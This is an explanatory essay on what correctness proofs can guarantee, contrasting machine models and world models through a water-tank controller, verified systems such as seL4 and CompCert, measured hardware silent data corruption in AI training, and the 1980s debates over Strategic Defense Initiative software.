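# Machine models, world models and what a correctness proof can guarantee about an AI system

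## What does a correctness proof establish, and what does it take for granted?

A correctness proof shows that a computer program meets a specification, given stated assumptions. Computer scientists began to work out how to construct such proofs in the 1960s, and researchers have since completed one for an operating system kernel. Proofs are appealing because they cover every case their assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried.

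A correctness proof assumes that its mathematical description of the computer is accurate and, if the claim concerns anything outside the computer, that its description of the surroundings is accurate too. If either description is wrong in a way that matters, the system can fail even if the proof contains no mistakes. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this in the 1980s, and it now matters in practice to people who hope to prove that an AI system will do no harm.

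A specification formally states what a system must do, and a program gives the instructions for doing it. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) illustrates the difference with a milk round. The specification might be to make one delivery at each store while driving the shortest possible total distance. The program would be the route: four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocer's on the corner, and so on. The specification does not give the route, and somebody has to show that the chosen route meets the specification.

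The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare gave the classic method for proving such a thing for all cases at once. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) used the example of a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The specification requires that, when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y.

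The equation holds at the start, because x = x + y × 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q only moves one y from the first term to the second. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y. This proves the result for all non-negative whole numbers without testing any of them. If y is 0, however, the subtraction changes nothing and the program runs forever. The theorem still holds because it covers only runs that end, which is why Hoare described the property as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

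Even this short proof depends on how the computer handles arithmetic. A computer has a largest integer, and Hoare listed three things that might happen when a program adds 1 to it: the operation never completes, the result stays at the maximum, or the result wraps round to 0. A proof that relies on one of these holds only on computers that behave that way. The machine model is the mathematical description of the computer that a proof assumes, covering its instructions, memory, arithmetic and timing.

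The division program needs nothing more, because its specification concerns only numbers inside the computer. A program that controls something also needs a world model, a formal description of the surroundings in which the system acts.

### A tank that must stay below 5 metres

Suppose a computer controls the valve on the pipe that fills a water tank, and the level must stay below 5 m. The tank has an area of 10 square metres. Water flows in at no more than 0.02 cubic metres a second, so the level rises by at most 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.002 m (2 mm) a second. The sensor is accurate to within 2 cm. The program takes a reading every 10 seconds, starting when the tank is well below the limit, and signals the valve to shut at the first reading of 4.90 m or more. The valve takes 20 seconds to shut and then stays shut.

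To find the worst case, take the last reading before the one that triggers the order. It was below 4.90 m, so the true level was below 4.92 m. Ten seconds pass before the next reading, and the water rises by at most 2 cm, to less than 4.94 m. The order goes out. The valve then needs its 20 seconds, and the proof assumes the worst, that the full flow continues until the last moment. That adds at most another 4 cm. After that nothing flows in. The whole argument fits on a line:

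4.90 + 0.02 + 0.002 × (10 + 20) = 4.98 m

If no reading ever reaches 4.90 m, the level never gets as far as 4.94 m. Either way it cannot pass 4.98 m, which leaves 2 cm to spare. (The sum ignores the time the computer spends comparing two numbers. A delay of ten milliseconds would add two hundredths of a millimetre.)

Some of the proof's assumptions belong to the machine model: the memory keeps the threshold the programmer stored, the comparison is correct, the timer fires every 10 seconds, and the computer sends the order at once. The rest belong to the world model. They include the tank's area, the limit on the inflow, the sensor's error and the valve's speed. They also include two assumptions that are easy to forget to write down: water can enter only through the pipe, and a shut valve does not leak.

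### Three failures that leave the proof intact

The program stores its threshold in centimetres as the number 490, which is 111101010 in binary. If a stray particle flips the digit worth 16 from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes 506. The program then doesn't order the valve to shut until the reading is 5.06 m, and the level can reach 5.14 m. Other flips are less dangerous. If the digit worth 1 flips, the threshold becomes 491 and the worst case is 4.99 m, which is still within the limit. If any 1 flips to 0, the valve shuts too early, but the only effect is that the tank holds less water.

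In the machine model, a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it. Physical memory can also change in other ways. Such a difference between the machine model and the physical computer's behaviour is a machine-model gap. The philosopher James Fetzer based his 1988 attack on program verification on the fact that people can know a physical computer's behaviour only from experience. Practitioners readily concede the memory example. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, write in *What the Proofs Assume* that the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory.

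In the second failure, the computer works perfectly, but a storm raises the inflow to 0.05 cubic metres a second, so the level rises by 5 mm a second. Over the same 30 seconds the water rises 15 cm instead of 6, and the worst case becomes 4.92 + 0.15 = 5.07 m. Some storms would do no harm. If the sensor reads 2 cm high and takes its reading at just the right moment, the order goes out at a true level of 4.88 m and the water stops at 4.98 m. An operator who saw this happen once or twice might conclude that the controller can handle storms.

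This is a world-model gap, meaning a difference between the world model and the real surroundings that matters for the property claimed. Every model leaves things out, so not every difference is a gap. The tank's world model omits the water's temperature, which hardly counts as a gap for a claim about the level. Not every breach of the assumed inflow would cause an overflow either, because with these numbers the 2 cm of slack absorbs anything up to about 0.027 cubic metres a second. A few years before Fetzer's article, Smith argued against trusting proofs of missile-defence software on the basis of gaps of this kind.

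The third failure can happen even when the computer works and there is no storm. Polluted water comes down the pipe at a modest rate, and the controller fills the tank with it, keeping the level below 5 m as required. The people who commissioned the system wanted drinking water, but their specification covered only the water's level and not its quality. A difference between the specification and what people wanted is called an intention gap.

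Smith gives an example of how hard these gaps are to close. A programmer who wants to split a number C into two factors specifies two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program passes its proof, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14, and it will return 1 and C for every other number too. The programmer adds a clause that neither factor may be 1 and proves the new version correct, but it could now return −1 and −14.

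The derivation contains no mistake in any of the three tank failures. It shows that *if* the assumptions hold, the level stays below 4.98 m. This conditional remains true when a bit flip or a storm makes an assumption false, but the proof then gives no information about the level. In the polluted water case, the assumptions hold and the level does stay below 4.98 m.

A derivation can itself contain mistakes. *Certified Software* lists what can still go wrong after a computer has checked a proof, including an inconsistent logic, a bug in the checking program, a machine model that doesn't match the hardware, and a specification that doesn't capture the human or physical world. The first two seem less worrying. Designers can keep the checker small enough to verify by hand, and the seL4 developers tell anyone uneasy about their proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

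### From the program to the specification, and from there to the world

The tank argument ran the computer and the water together. Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, separate them. Their scheme uses a narrower sense of "specification" and adds the word "requirement". The requirement is a condition on the surroundings, here that the level stays below 5 m. The specification describes what happens at the boundary between the computer and its surroundings, here that the computer sends the shut signal at the first reading of 4.90 m or more. Write M for the description of the computer, P for the program, S for the specification, W for knowledge about the surroundings and R for the requirement. A guarantee then takes two steps:

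M and P together imply S.

S and W together imply R.

M is the machine model. W is the world model, or domain knowledge, which consists of facts that hold whether or not anyone installs the computer. Together, the steps of the proof show that M, the program P and W imply the requirements R.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through a small example, the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier to a halfway position, and it then keeps moving by itself and nudges the visitor inside. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. A programmer cannot implement that requirement directly, because the computer gets no signal when a person enters and cannot make anyone pay. It does get a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the turnstile.

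Two facts about the turnstile connect the requirement to what the computer can control. Nobody enters without pushing first, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, a rule about when to lock and unlock is enough to meet the requirement, and that rule can be written using only signals that the computer can send or receive. Jackson and Zave asserted the second fact only for as long as lock and unlock signals alternate. They declined to describe what happens otherwise, because the mechanism might ignore an extra signal or might break. Someone watching the gate could discover that either fact is false. For example, a child who climbs over the barrier enters without pushing, and inspecting the program would not reveal this.

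They also justified the step from a requirement to a specification by the properties of the environment, and the step from a specification to a program by the properties of the computer.

In each of the three gaps, a different premise is false. The flipped bit makes M false. The computer no longer does what the program prescribes, so S fails, and R may fail with it. The storm makes W false, so the tank overflows even though M and S remain true and the signal goes out on time. In the case of the polluted water, M, W, S and R are all true, but a premise that appears in neither line is false, namely that R expresses what people wanted. The omission began in the requirement and carried over into the specification.

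An engineer could tell the cases apart from the controller's log, if the log survived the memory corruption. If the log shows a reading above 4.90 m and no shut signal, the fault lies with the computer, since the program was proved correct. If the signal went out on time and the water still passed 5 m, some assumption about the inflow, the tank, the sensor or the valve was false. If the level never passed 5 m and the town is still complaining, the requirement itself may be wrong.

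### Claims about the inside of a computer and claims about its effects

Some claims need only M and P, such as the claim that the division program returns the right remainder, or that the tank controller sends the shut signal at the first reading of 4.90 m or more. These claims concern internal states or outputs, so a storm cannot make them false. A guarantee about effects is a claim about what happens outside the computer, such as that the tank does not overflow. It needs both steps, because neither M nor P describes the water.

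The best-known proof of a working system's software covers only the first step. The abstract of *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* describes a proof that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The specification concerns only how the kernel behaves, so the proof includes no description of a town or a reservoir.

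Claims of this kind still rest on assumptions, and the seL4 project lists its own. The project has since verified the compiler's output on some types of processor, so it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct on those. It still assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (for the ARM version) and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The developers know that one assumption is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel, but the model omits timing, and a program may be able to infer something from how long an operation takes. They still regard the theorem as valid for the channels in the model.

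Users, though, are usually more interested in the claim about effects. Smith complained that designers under pressure to prove something fall back on internal actions. They show that the system will raise a certain line by 3 volts, when everyone needs to know whether it will launch a missile only if the attack is real. The logician Jon Barwise made the same distinction while trying to calm the dispute that Fetzer had started. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) reserved "program correctness" for the match between a program running on a machine and the algorithm it is meant to carry out. He used "computer system correctness" for the broader question of whether the machine carries out its task in the real world. He wrote that proving the latter requires reliable models of both the computer and its environment, including the people who use the system.

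One can always weaken the claim by making it conditional on the world model: if the inflow never exceeds 0.02 cubic metres a second, and the valve, sensor and tank are as described, the level stays below 5 m. A storm that pushes the inflow above that limit does not refute this claim. But people living downhill want to know whether the tank will overflow, and somebody has to find out how hard it can rain to answer that.

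## How far can a physical computer depart from the machine model?

Even a claim about the inside of a computer depends on the machine model being true of the physical machine. Fetzer objected that no proof can establish this. His article *Program verification* (1988) distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it as they can about triangles. A program, in Fetzer's sense, sits in a machine's memory and causes things to happen there. People can learn what it will do only from experience, so their conclusions are uncertain. He concluded that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, is "not even a theoretical possibility".

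W. R. Bevier, M. K. Smith and W. D. Young replied in a letter to the same journal. (M. K. Smith is not Brian Cantwell Smith.) In a passage that Barwise quotes, they conceded that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts. An AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the physical gate is a handful of transistors whose output voltage nearly always falls in the right range. They argued that once the model reaches the level of gates, the remaining gap is too small for Fetzer's objection to matter, and that anyone who sees no useful relation between the gate and its Boolean function must also give up on physical science. They described the goal of verification as highly accurate prediction, not mathematical certainty.

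Fetzer and his critics therefore agreed on more than their angry exchange suggests. Fetzer denied that proofs give certainty about machines, and Bevier, Smith and Young did not claim otherwise. The two sides disagreed about whether the remaining uncertainty is worth worrying about. That depends on how many layers of the system the proofs cover and how often the hardware beneath those layers malfunctions.

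In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Lawrence Paulson (2025) argues that the objection works only against someone who thinks verification lets engineers stop testing completely. McCarthy (1989) came close to this view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, where he said the field's goal was to eliminate testing programs on cases. In the same draft, though, he warned that the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe it and the compiler may be wrong. Paulson asked a seL4 developer what the team still tests. The answer included the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and even some verified code, to confirm that it does what people intended. Paulson does not think testing can replace proof either. A driver can judge a car from a short trip, but a computer system can work well in tests and still fail under a very specific condition,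 like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Moving the boundary down

In the 1980s, even a project that had verified its source code still had to trust everything below it. In *Toward Verified Execution Environments* (1987), Bevier, Hunt and Young called this a "considerable assurance gap" between the specified system and the compiled code running on hardware. Two years later, they and their colleagues at Computational Logic Inc. published proofs that closed much of this gap.

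The company's verified stack had four parts: a gate-level microprocessor design, an assembler, a compiler for a small language, and a simple operating system kernel. One proof shows that the compiler's assembly code behaves as the source program prescribes, another that the machine code behaves as the assembly code prescribes, and another that the gates carry out the machine code. Each proof establishes something that had been an assumption at the layer above.

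The first version of the processor, the FM8502, was also a good example for Fetzer's side. According to a history of the project from the University of Texas at Austin, nobody could manufacture it because its design was incompatible with commercial fabrication tools, partly because single gates had to drive an unrealistic number of others. The proof was correct, but it described gates that could not exist in silicon. Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock then designed and verified a successor, the FM9001, which a manufacturer built. A colleague compiled a program that plays Nim and ran it on the chip. Nobody had tested the chip, the compiler or the program in the conventional way, yet all three worked the first time. This is the kind of accurate prediction that Bevier, Smith and Young had promised, although one small program on one chip can't show how often such chips fail.

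Later projects verified software that people use commercially, though their proofs did not reach as low a level. Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, with a proof that originally extended down to assembly code for PowerPC processors. Version 3.16 (2025) also covers ARM, RISC-V and x86. The theorem, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state it in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, is that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source if the compiler succeeds and the source program does nothing that the language leaves undefined.

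The proof needs someone to write a formal account of what each assembly instruction does. Monniaux and Boulmé remark that compiler writers typically find this hard to get right and rely on extensive testing to catch the errors. The proof therefore still depends on a machine model, but the model now assumes that the processor executes these instructions as described, rather than that the computer runs C correctly.

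The seL4 proof, which reaches the binary code on some processors, rests on more than the assembly code, boot code and correct hardware mentioned earlier. Its developers also list these assumptions:

- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- Caches, which hold fast copies of memory, work as advertised, and so does the buffer that stores recent address translations. Hand-written code manages both correctly, and managing them does not change the kernel's behaviour.
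- Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Many other devices can do so in practice, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. Such devices must be absent, or somebody must verify the software that drives them.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved the conditions that they believe this requires, but their proof checker does not confirm that the list is complete.

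The developers think that researchers could in principle prove most of this, since at least two groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management elsewhere. They also accept that a proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which other methods have to validate. Their position on this principle is very close to Fetzer's.

### What remains below the proofs

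A proof that a chip's design is correct covers every chip built to that design, as long as the chip behaves as designed. This condition fails when a radiation particle flips a stored bit, as in the tank controller. The fault is usually temporary, since the memory cell works normally once the program writes to it again.

Some processors have lasting faults that make them return incorrect results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists manufacturing defects, undetected design bugs and temporary faults among the causes. A defective chip might multiply correctly for months and then get one particular pair of numbers wrong.

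The way a program uses memory can also corrupt it. Memory cells are packed closely together and store bits as tiny electrical charges. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough in a short time, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. In the machine model, reading one address never changes another. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine may be able to exploit this difference. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto caused such flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, and showed that one well-placed flip in a neural network's stored weights could cut its accuracy at recognising images from about 80% to under 1%.

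Unlike all of these problems, timing leaks occur even when the computer is working correctly, and seL4's secrecy proof does not cover them. Suppose a program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first three letters are correct than one whose first letter is wrong. Every output matches the machine model, but someone who measures the delay can learn part of the password.

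### How often hardware goes wrong

Operators of large data centres have the best data on hardware faults, because a fault that the owner of one machine would never notice occurs regularly among a hundred thousand. Slides by the computer scientist Thomas Herault cite a 2009 study of Google's data centres in which 8% of memory modules had at least one error a year.

In 2021 Google's engineers reported a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes hundreds of defective processors that Facebook (now Meta) had found among hundreds of thousands of servers. Radiation could not explain all the errors, because some were repeatable and came from the devices themselves. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's rate at about 1 machine in 1,000.

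Newer data come from AI training, which runs one calculation on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) for weeks. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of these to silent corruption, or one every nine days, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

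Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for such errors continuously during training at ByteDance. In 35 million GPU-hours they confirmed 18 incidents:

35,000,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

A single GPU would need about 220 years to accumulate that many hours, while a cluster of 10,000 needs about eight days. The average can mislead, because all 18 incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs and most of the chips never produced a detected error. The count is also a minimum, because Lei and colleagues could include only the corruption that somebody caught.

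A hardware fault can be hard to recognise even when its effects are large. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, describe ten training runs that engineers at ByteDance started from the same saved state. In the first two, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) spiked. The next two went normally, but spikes returned in several later runs, at different steps each time. The cause turned out to be a defective GPU, whereas a programming mistake would normally show up at the same point in every run.

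Hardware can also satisfy the machine model when it is installed and violate it later. Zheng and colleagues found only 25% of their confirmed cases during testing before deployment, while about 40% appeared roughly a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to wear from intensive computation, which gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that heat also makes corruption more likely. seL4's assumption that the hardware runs "within its operating conditions" may therefore not be enough, since a chip can stay within its rated limits for a year and still make more arithmetic errors by the end.

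### Error correction, duplicate computers and screening

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check digits with each word of data. If one digit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the circuit flips it back. In the tank example, the circuit would have restored the threshold from 506 to 490 before the program used it. If two digits flip, the usual codes can detect the error but not correct it, and they may miss three or more flips entirely. Herault's slides cite a study of a supercomputer with error correction switched off that recorded thousands of memory faults, many of them simultaneous double flips.

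Error correction gives much less protection against a processor that miscalculates. If a faulty chip adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with check digits that match 5. Zheng and colleagues found that standard error correction missed the faults in their defective GPUs for this reason. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated gate-level faults in a data-centre GPU, found that single-bit flips, the textbook example, were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned results into zero or infinity.

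Duplicate computers can detect miscalculations. If two machines run the same program on the same inputs and return different answers, at least one is wrong. With three machines, a majority vote can reject a single wrong answer. If each machine is wrong once in a million runs and the faults are independent, two machines are wrong together once in a trillion runs. But if 1% of the faults have a common cause that makes both machines return the same wrong answer, they agree on a wrong answer once in a hundred million runs, ten thousand times as often.

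A shared design error is the clearest common cause. Two copies of a processor with the same mistake in its division circuit will return the same wrong quotient, so comparing their results will not reveal the error. A bug in a shared compiler has the same effect. A shared power supply or cooling failure is often easier to detect, because two overheating machines will probably make different errors and so disagree. The comparison then reveals a fault, even if no working machine is left to finish the job. Engineers can reduce the risk by using processors of different designs, but they then have to build and check everything twice.

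Duplicating a whole training run would double the computation, so engineers also use checks that require less. One uses a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training a neural network. For matrices A and B, adding up each row of the product AB gives the same numbers as multiplying A by the row sums of B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which sum to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row would have summed to 97 instead of 93, revealing the error. For large matrices, the check takes far less computation than a second multiplication.

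AI training uses low-precision numbers, however, so ordinary rounding makes the two sums differ even on healthy hardware. Lei and colleagues' system therefore keeps the sums at higher precision, treats a mismatch as only a possible error, and repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The system slowed training by 0.86%. After they deployed it, other methods found only one corruption that it had missed.

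Screening catches only some faulty chips before they cause harm. Lei and colleagues put the detection rate of NVIDIA's diagnostic tests at about 70%, while Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of their defective devices. The figures come from different tests and different sets of faulty chips, but either rate would leave a sizeable share of faulty chips in service. The faults depend on the data and often don't repeat. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and it went wrong once. Zheng and colleagues had more success when they reran the exact workload that had failed and compared the results across machines, but this method can be used only after a failure.

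### Why the gap may be serious for AI

The verified systems described above are small. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of vehicles that run on seL4, acknowledges that most of the vehicles' software had no proof, because the field was not ready for that scale. A large AI model depends on GPUs, their drivers, compilers that turn mathematical operations into GPU instructions, numerical libraries, and software that coordinates thousands of chips. Most of this has no proof comparable to seL4's or CompCert's. Even a verified kernel underneath would not be enough, because GPUs ordinarily access the computer's memory directly, and seL4's proof assumes that no unverified device does so.

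The companies that run this equipment judge it by a different standard. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had only NVIDIA's. Engineers had to resolve failures that included silent corruption. They regard the results as correct because the training loss on the two makes of chip differs by no more than 0.3%. That test is sensible for training, but a theorem about what a particular network computes requires the network's numbers to match the machine model's or stay within a proven margin of them.

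Rounding alone can make a proven guarantee fail on the deployed network. Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order. If an input is close to the boundary between two answers, the network can therefore give a different answer from the one proved.

The measured rates suggest that random faults are a smaller problem for any single answer than for a long training run. If a model uses eight GPUs for ten seconds to produce an answer, and GPUs in service fail at the rate Lei and colleagues measured in training (nobody has shown this), silent corruption would affect about one answer in 90 million. The risk would be much higher for a user whose requests kept going to a faulty chip, and a service that produces billions of answers would still return some corrupted ones.

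These averages also apply only when nobody is looking for the faults. Disturbance errors and timing leaks can be very rare in ordinary use and still be easy to produce for an attacker who chooses an access pattern or measurement for its effect, or for an automated search that finds one by chance.

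## What did critics of strategic defence software say about models of the world?

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its software would have to detect a Soviet attack, work out where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. In *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams describes a system that would track thousands of missile launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes. An official study in 1983 estimated that the software would need ten million lines of code.

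The best-known critics of such a system worried more about the assumptions about the sky and the enemy built into its software than about faulty chips, though these could also have harmed it. On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the SDI office. Brian Cantwell Smith had written *The Limits of Correctness* for a congress of physicians that opened in Budapest the same day.

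### The moon over Thule

Smith begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers held an informal conference and decided that an attack was very unlikely, because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports.

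The Air Force's own account, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, supports most of Smith's story. It confirms the date and the moon's role, and adds that the alarm reached the highest level then in use. But Ray gives a different reason for the staff's dismissal of the alarm, which is that the system never predicted where any missile would land. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts describe people calmly checking the system and others a "sense of panic". The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes a report that people quickly understood to be false. Common sense about Khrushchev may therefore have mattered less than Smith thought, though the designers' omission is not in dispute.

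The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarises it, asked for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The moon is about eighty times as far away as the radar's estimated range, which may be why nobody included it. The plans also called for a second type of radar to track individual objects, partly to reduce false alarms, but budget cuts had delayed it and construction at Thule started only that October. Ray doesn't claim that this radar would have recognised the moon.

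Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles driving near the antennas set off alarms, as did equipment used to maintain the receivers. Satellites and their fragments caused the next problem, which engineers dealt with in July 1961. The Air Force had issued its requirement within weeks of the first satellite launch, and in response to it, but by 1961 there were many more satellites. In under a year, the staff found several errors in their world model by running the system, and fixed them.

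### Smith's argument

Smith starts with what a designer does before writing a program. Someone designing a system to give patients a drug has to decide which facts about a patient matter. The designer can ignore taste in music but probably not weight. Every model has to leave out nearly everything, because nobody could act while attending to every detail. Smith therefore calls models partial, but says that action is not, since the drug goes into the whole patient, including whatever the designer left out.

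His everyday example is a traffic light. Detectors under the road respond to metal, so they pick up cars, but a bicycle may contain too little metal to trigger them, and its rider is left waiting. He once saw the lights change while a tractor was still halfway across a junction, because it was slower than the vehicles the designers had in mind.

A branch of logic called model theory gives an exact account of how a program or formula corresponds to a model. Smith claimed that there was no comparable theory of how a model corresponds to the world. Programmers write both the specification and the program in terms of the same model, so a proof that the two agree concerns only how the program relates to the model. He wanted to call this agreement "relative consistency", and thought that calling it "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

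The argument applies to the 1960 alarm at Thule. A correct proof that the system's program met a formal specification would not have prevented the alarm if both the program and the specification were based on the assumption that the moon returns no radar signals.

Smith treats this as a separate problem from the intention gap in his factoring example. Both problems appear in his example of a company that orders refrigerators from a supplier. The contract requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a volume of half a cubic metre and a manufacturing cost below $100. It doesn't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles at whoever opens the door, which is an intention gap. The other problem appears when a customer puts a working toaster inside, or unplugs the refrigerator, and then complains about the temperature. As written, the contract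 requires the temperature to stay between 3 and 6 °C always, which no refrigerator can do. The company must also specify the conditions of use, and Smith's examples (upside down, in outer space, spinning at 10,000 revolutions a minute) suggest that the list of exclusions has no natural end.

He still thought proofs were useful, because constructing one makes people write their model down in detail, and they find many bugs along the way. But he thought proof could only supplement experience in the real setting, and he hoped SDI's software would never get that experience.

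Smith argued that simulation can't replace real-world testing, because a simulation is itself built from a model. It tests only whether the program fits that model. If the inflow in a simulation of the water tank never exceeds the assumed limit, the tank won't overflow in a million runs, even if the real inflow could exceed that limit.

This goes slightly too far. The people who build a simulator can include things the programmer forgot, and they can use real data. Fifty years of recorded storms would be a fair test of the tank's assumed inflow. But a simulator can't include something its builders neither thought of nor had in their records, so one built in 1960 would have left out the moon unless somebody had thought to include it.

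Smith also knew that hardware could fail, and called it "by far the easiest" level to get right. He mentions a faulty chip that caused another false alarm, in June 1980. According to the National Security Archive, the 46-cent chip put 2s in place of some of the zeros in routine messages about missile launches, so displays showed 2 and then 200 missiles fired from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Unlike in the moon incident, the warning sensors showed nothing unusual, which helped commanders to call off any further response.

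### An enemy who can change the facts

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight essays Parnas submitted with his resignation. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and said he had no general objection to weapons research. Smith's argument applies to any program that acts in the world, whereas Parnas listed features, mostly concerning the world model, that would make this particular system's software untrustworthy.

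Programmers writing software that aims weapons have to make assumptions about the targets to decide how often to take readings, what to filter out as noise and how to recognise a missile. Nobody could be certain of the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys in advance, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of the battle. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result.

The water tank is a much easier case because an engineer can look up how hard it has rained, and the rain does not respond to the design of the tank. But a saboteur who knew the design would run a second pipe into the tank, because the proof assumes that there is only one.

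An attack would also destroy some of the sensors, weapons and communication links, and nobody could predict which ones. Parnas had seen software cope with the loss of components only when the likely failures were known from past experience, rare and statistically independent, and when the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought that SDI met none of these conditions. The amount of computing required would also depend on what the enemy launched, so programmers couldn't work out a worst case and show that the system would finish in time.

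Critics also argued that nobody could stage a realistic missile war to test the software beforehand, and that a real one would be over too quickly for people to fix bugs. With aircraft, engineers test even minor software changes extensively on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle. Bugs still turn up in combat, and people fix them there. Parnas describes programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

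Some people hoped artificial intelligence would help. In 1985, that term often meant a program that followed rules collected from human experts. Parnas pointed out that some of SDI's tasks might have no experts to copy. He asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at them in flight.

He also argued that the software's size would cause trouble even if every assumption about the enemy were true. The software would have to connect many sensors and weapons, each with its own large programs that other people would keep changing.

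### What Parnas said about proofs

The seventh essay asks whether mathematical proof could make the software reliable. Parnas gives five reasons why it could not, and three of them have nothing to do with the world:

- The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. Automatic provers could manage only programs several orders of magnitude smaller than SDI's.
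- Long, complicated proofs are unreliable when nobody reads them except their author, and even published mathematics contains mistakes.
- The most practical methods worked for programs that do one thing at a time. SDI would need many processes running at once, and proofs are harder when such processes share memory.

The other two concern the world, at least in part. Parnas said there was no specification to prove the program against. Someone could write one, but it might be wrong or incomplete, and no proof could show that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. In the preceding essay he explains why: "we do not have the information to write specifications that we can trust".

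He also pointed out that the system had to keep working even when parts of it were destroyed and its input data contained errors. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and it relied on "extremely unrealistic assumptions". This objection involves both models, because an enemy weapon comes from outside the computer but damages the computer itself.

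The objections about size and unread proofs have weakened since 1985. Parnas wrote that verification researchers would call a 500-line program large, whereas seL4's machine-checked proof covers about 10,000 lines. A ten-million-line system would still be a thousand times larger, but one can imagine researchers verifying a program of that size. Better proof techniques would not, however, have helped anyone find out what a Soviet decoy looked like. Parnas himself wrote that, even if size were not a problem, the lack of specifications would make a formal proof meaningless.

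### The case for the defence

John McCarthy thought the critics were claiming more than computer science could support. In his July 1985 drafts of *Computing for SDI*, he argued that no principle of the subject limits how large a reliable program can be. He called the requirements "completely undetermined" because physicists and engineers had not yet chosen the sensors and weapons, so ten million lines was as good or as bad an estimate as any other. He gave the example of the program AT&T used when it changed to electronic telephone switching. By his account, it was about ten million lines long and more complex in structure, and it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He added that the attackers' decoys would also depend on hard-to-debug programs, and that a defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

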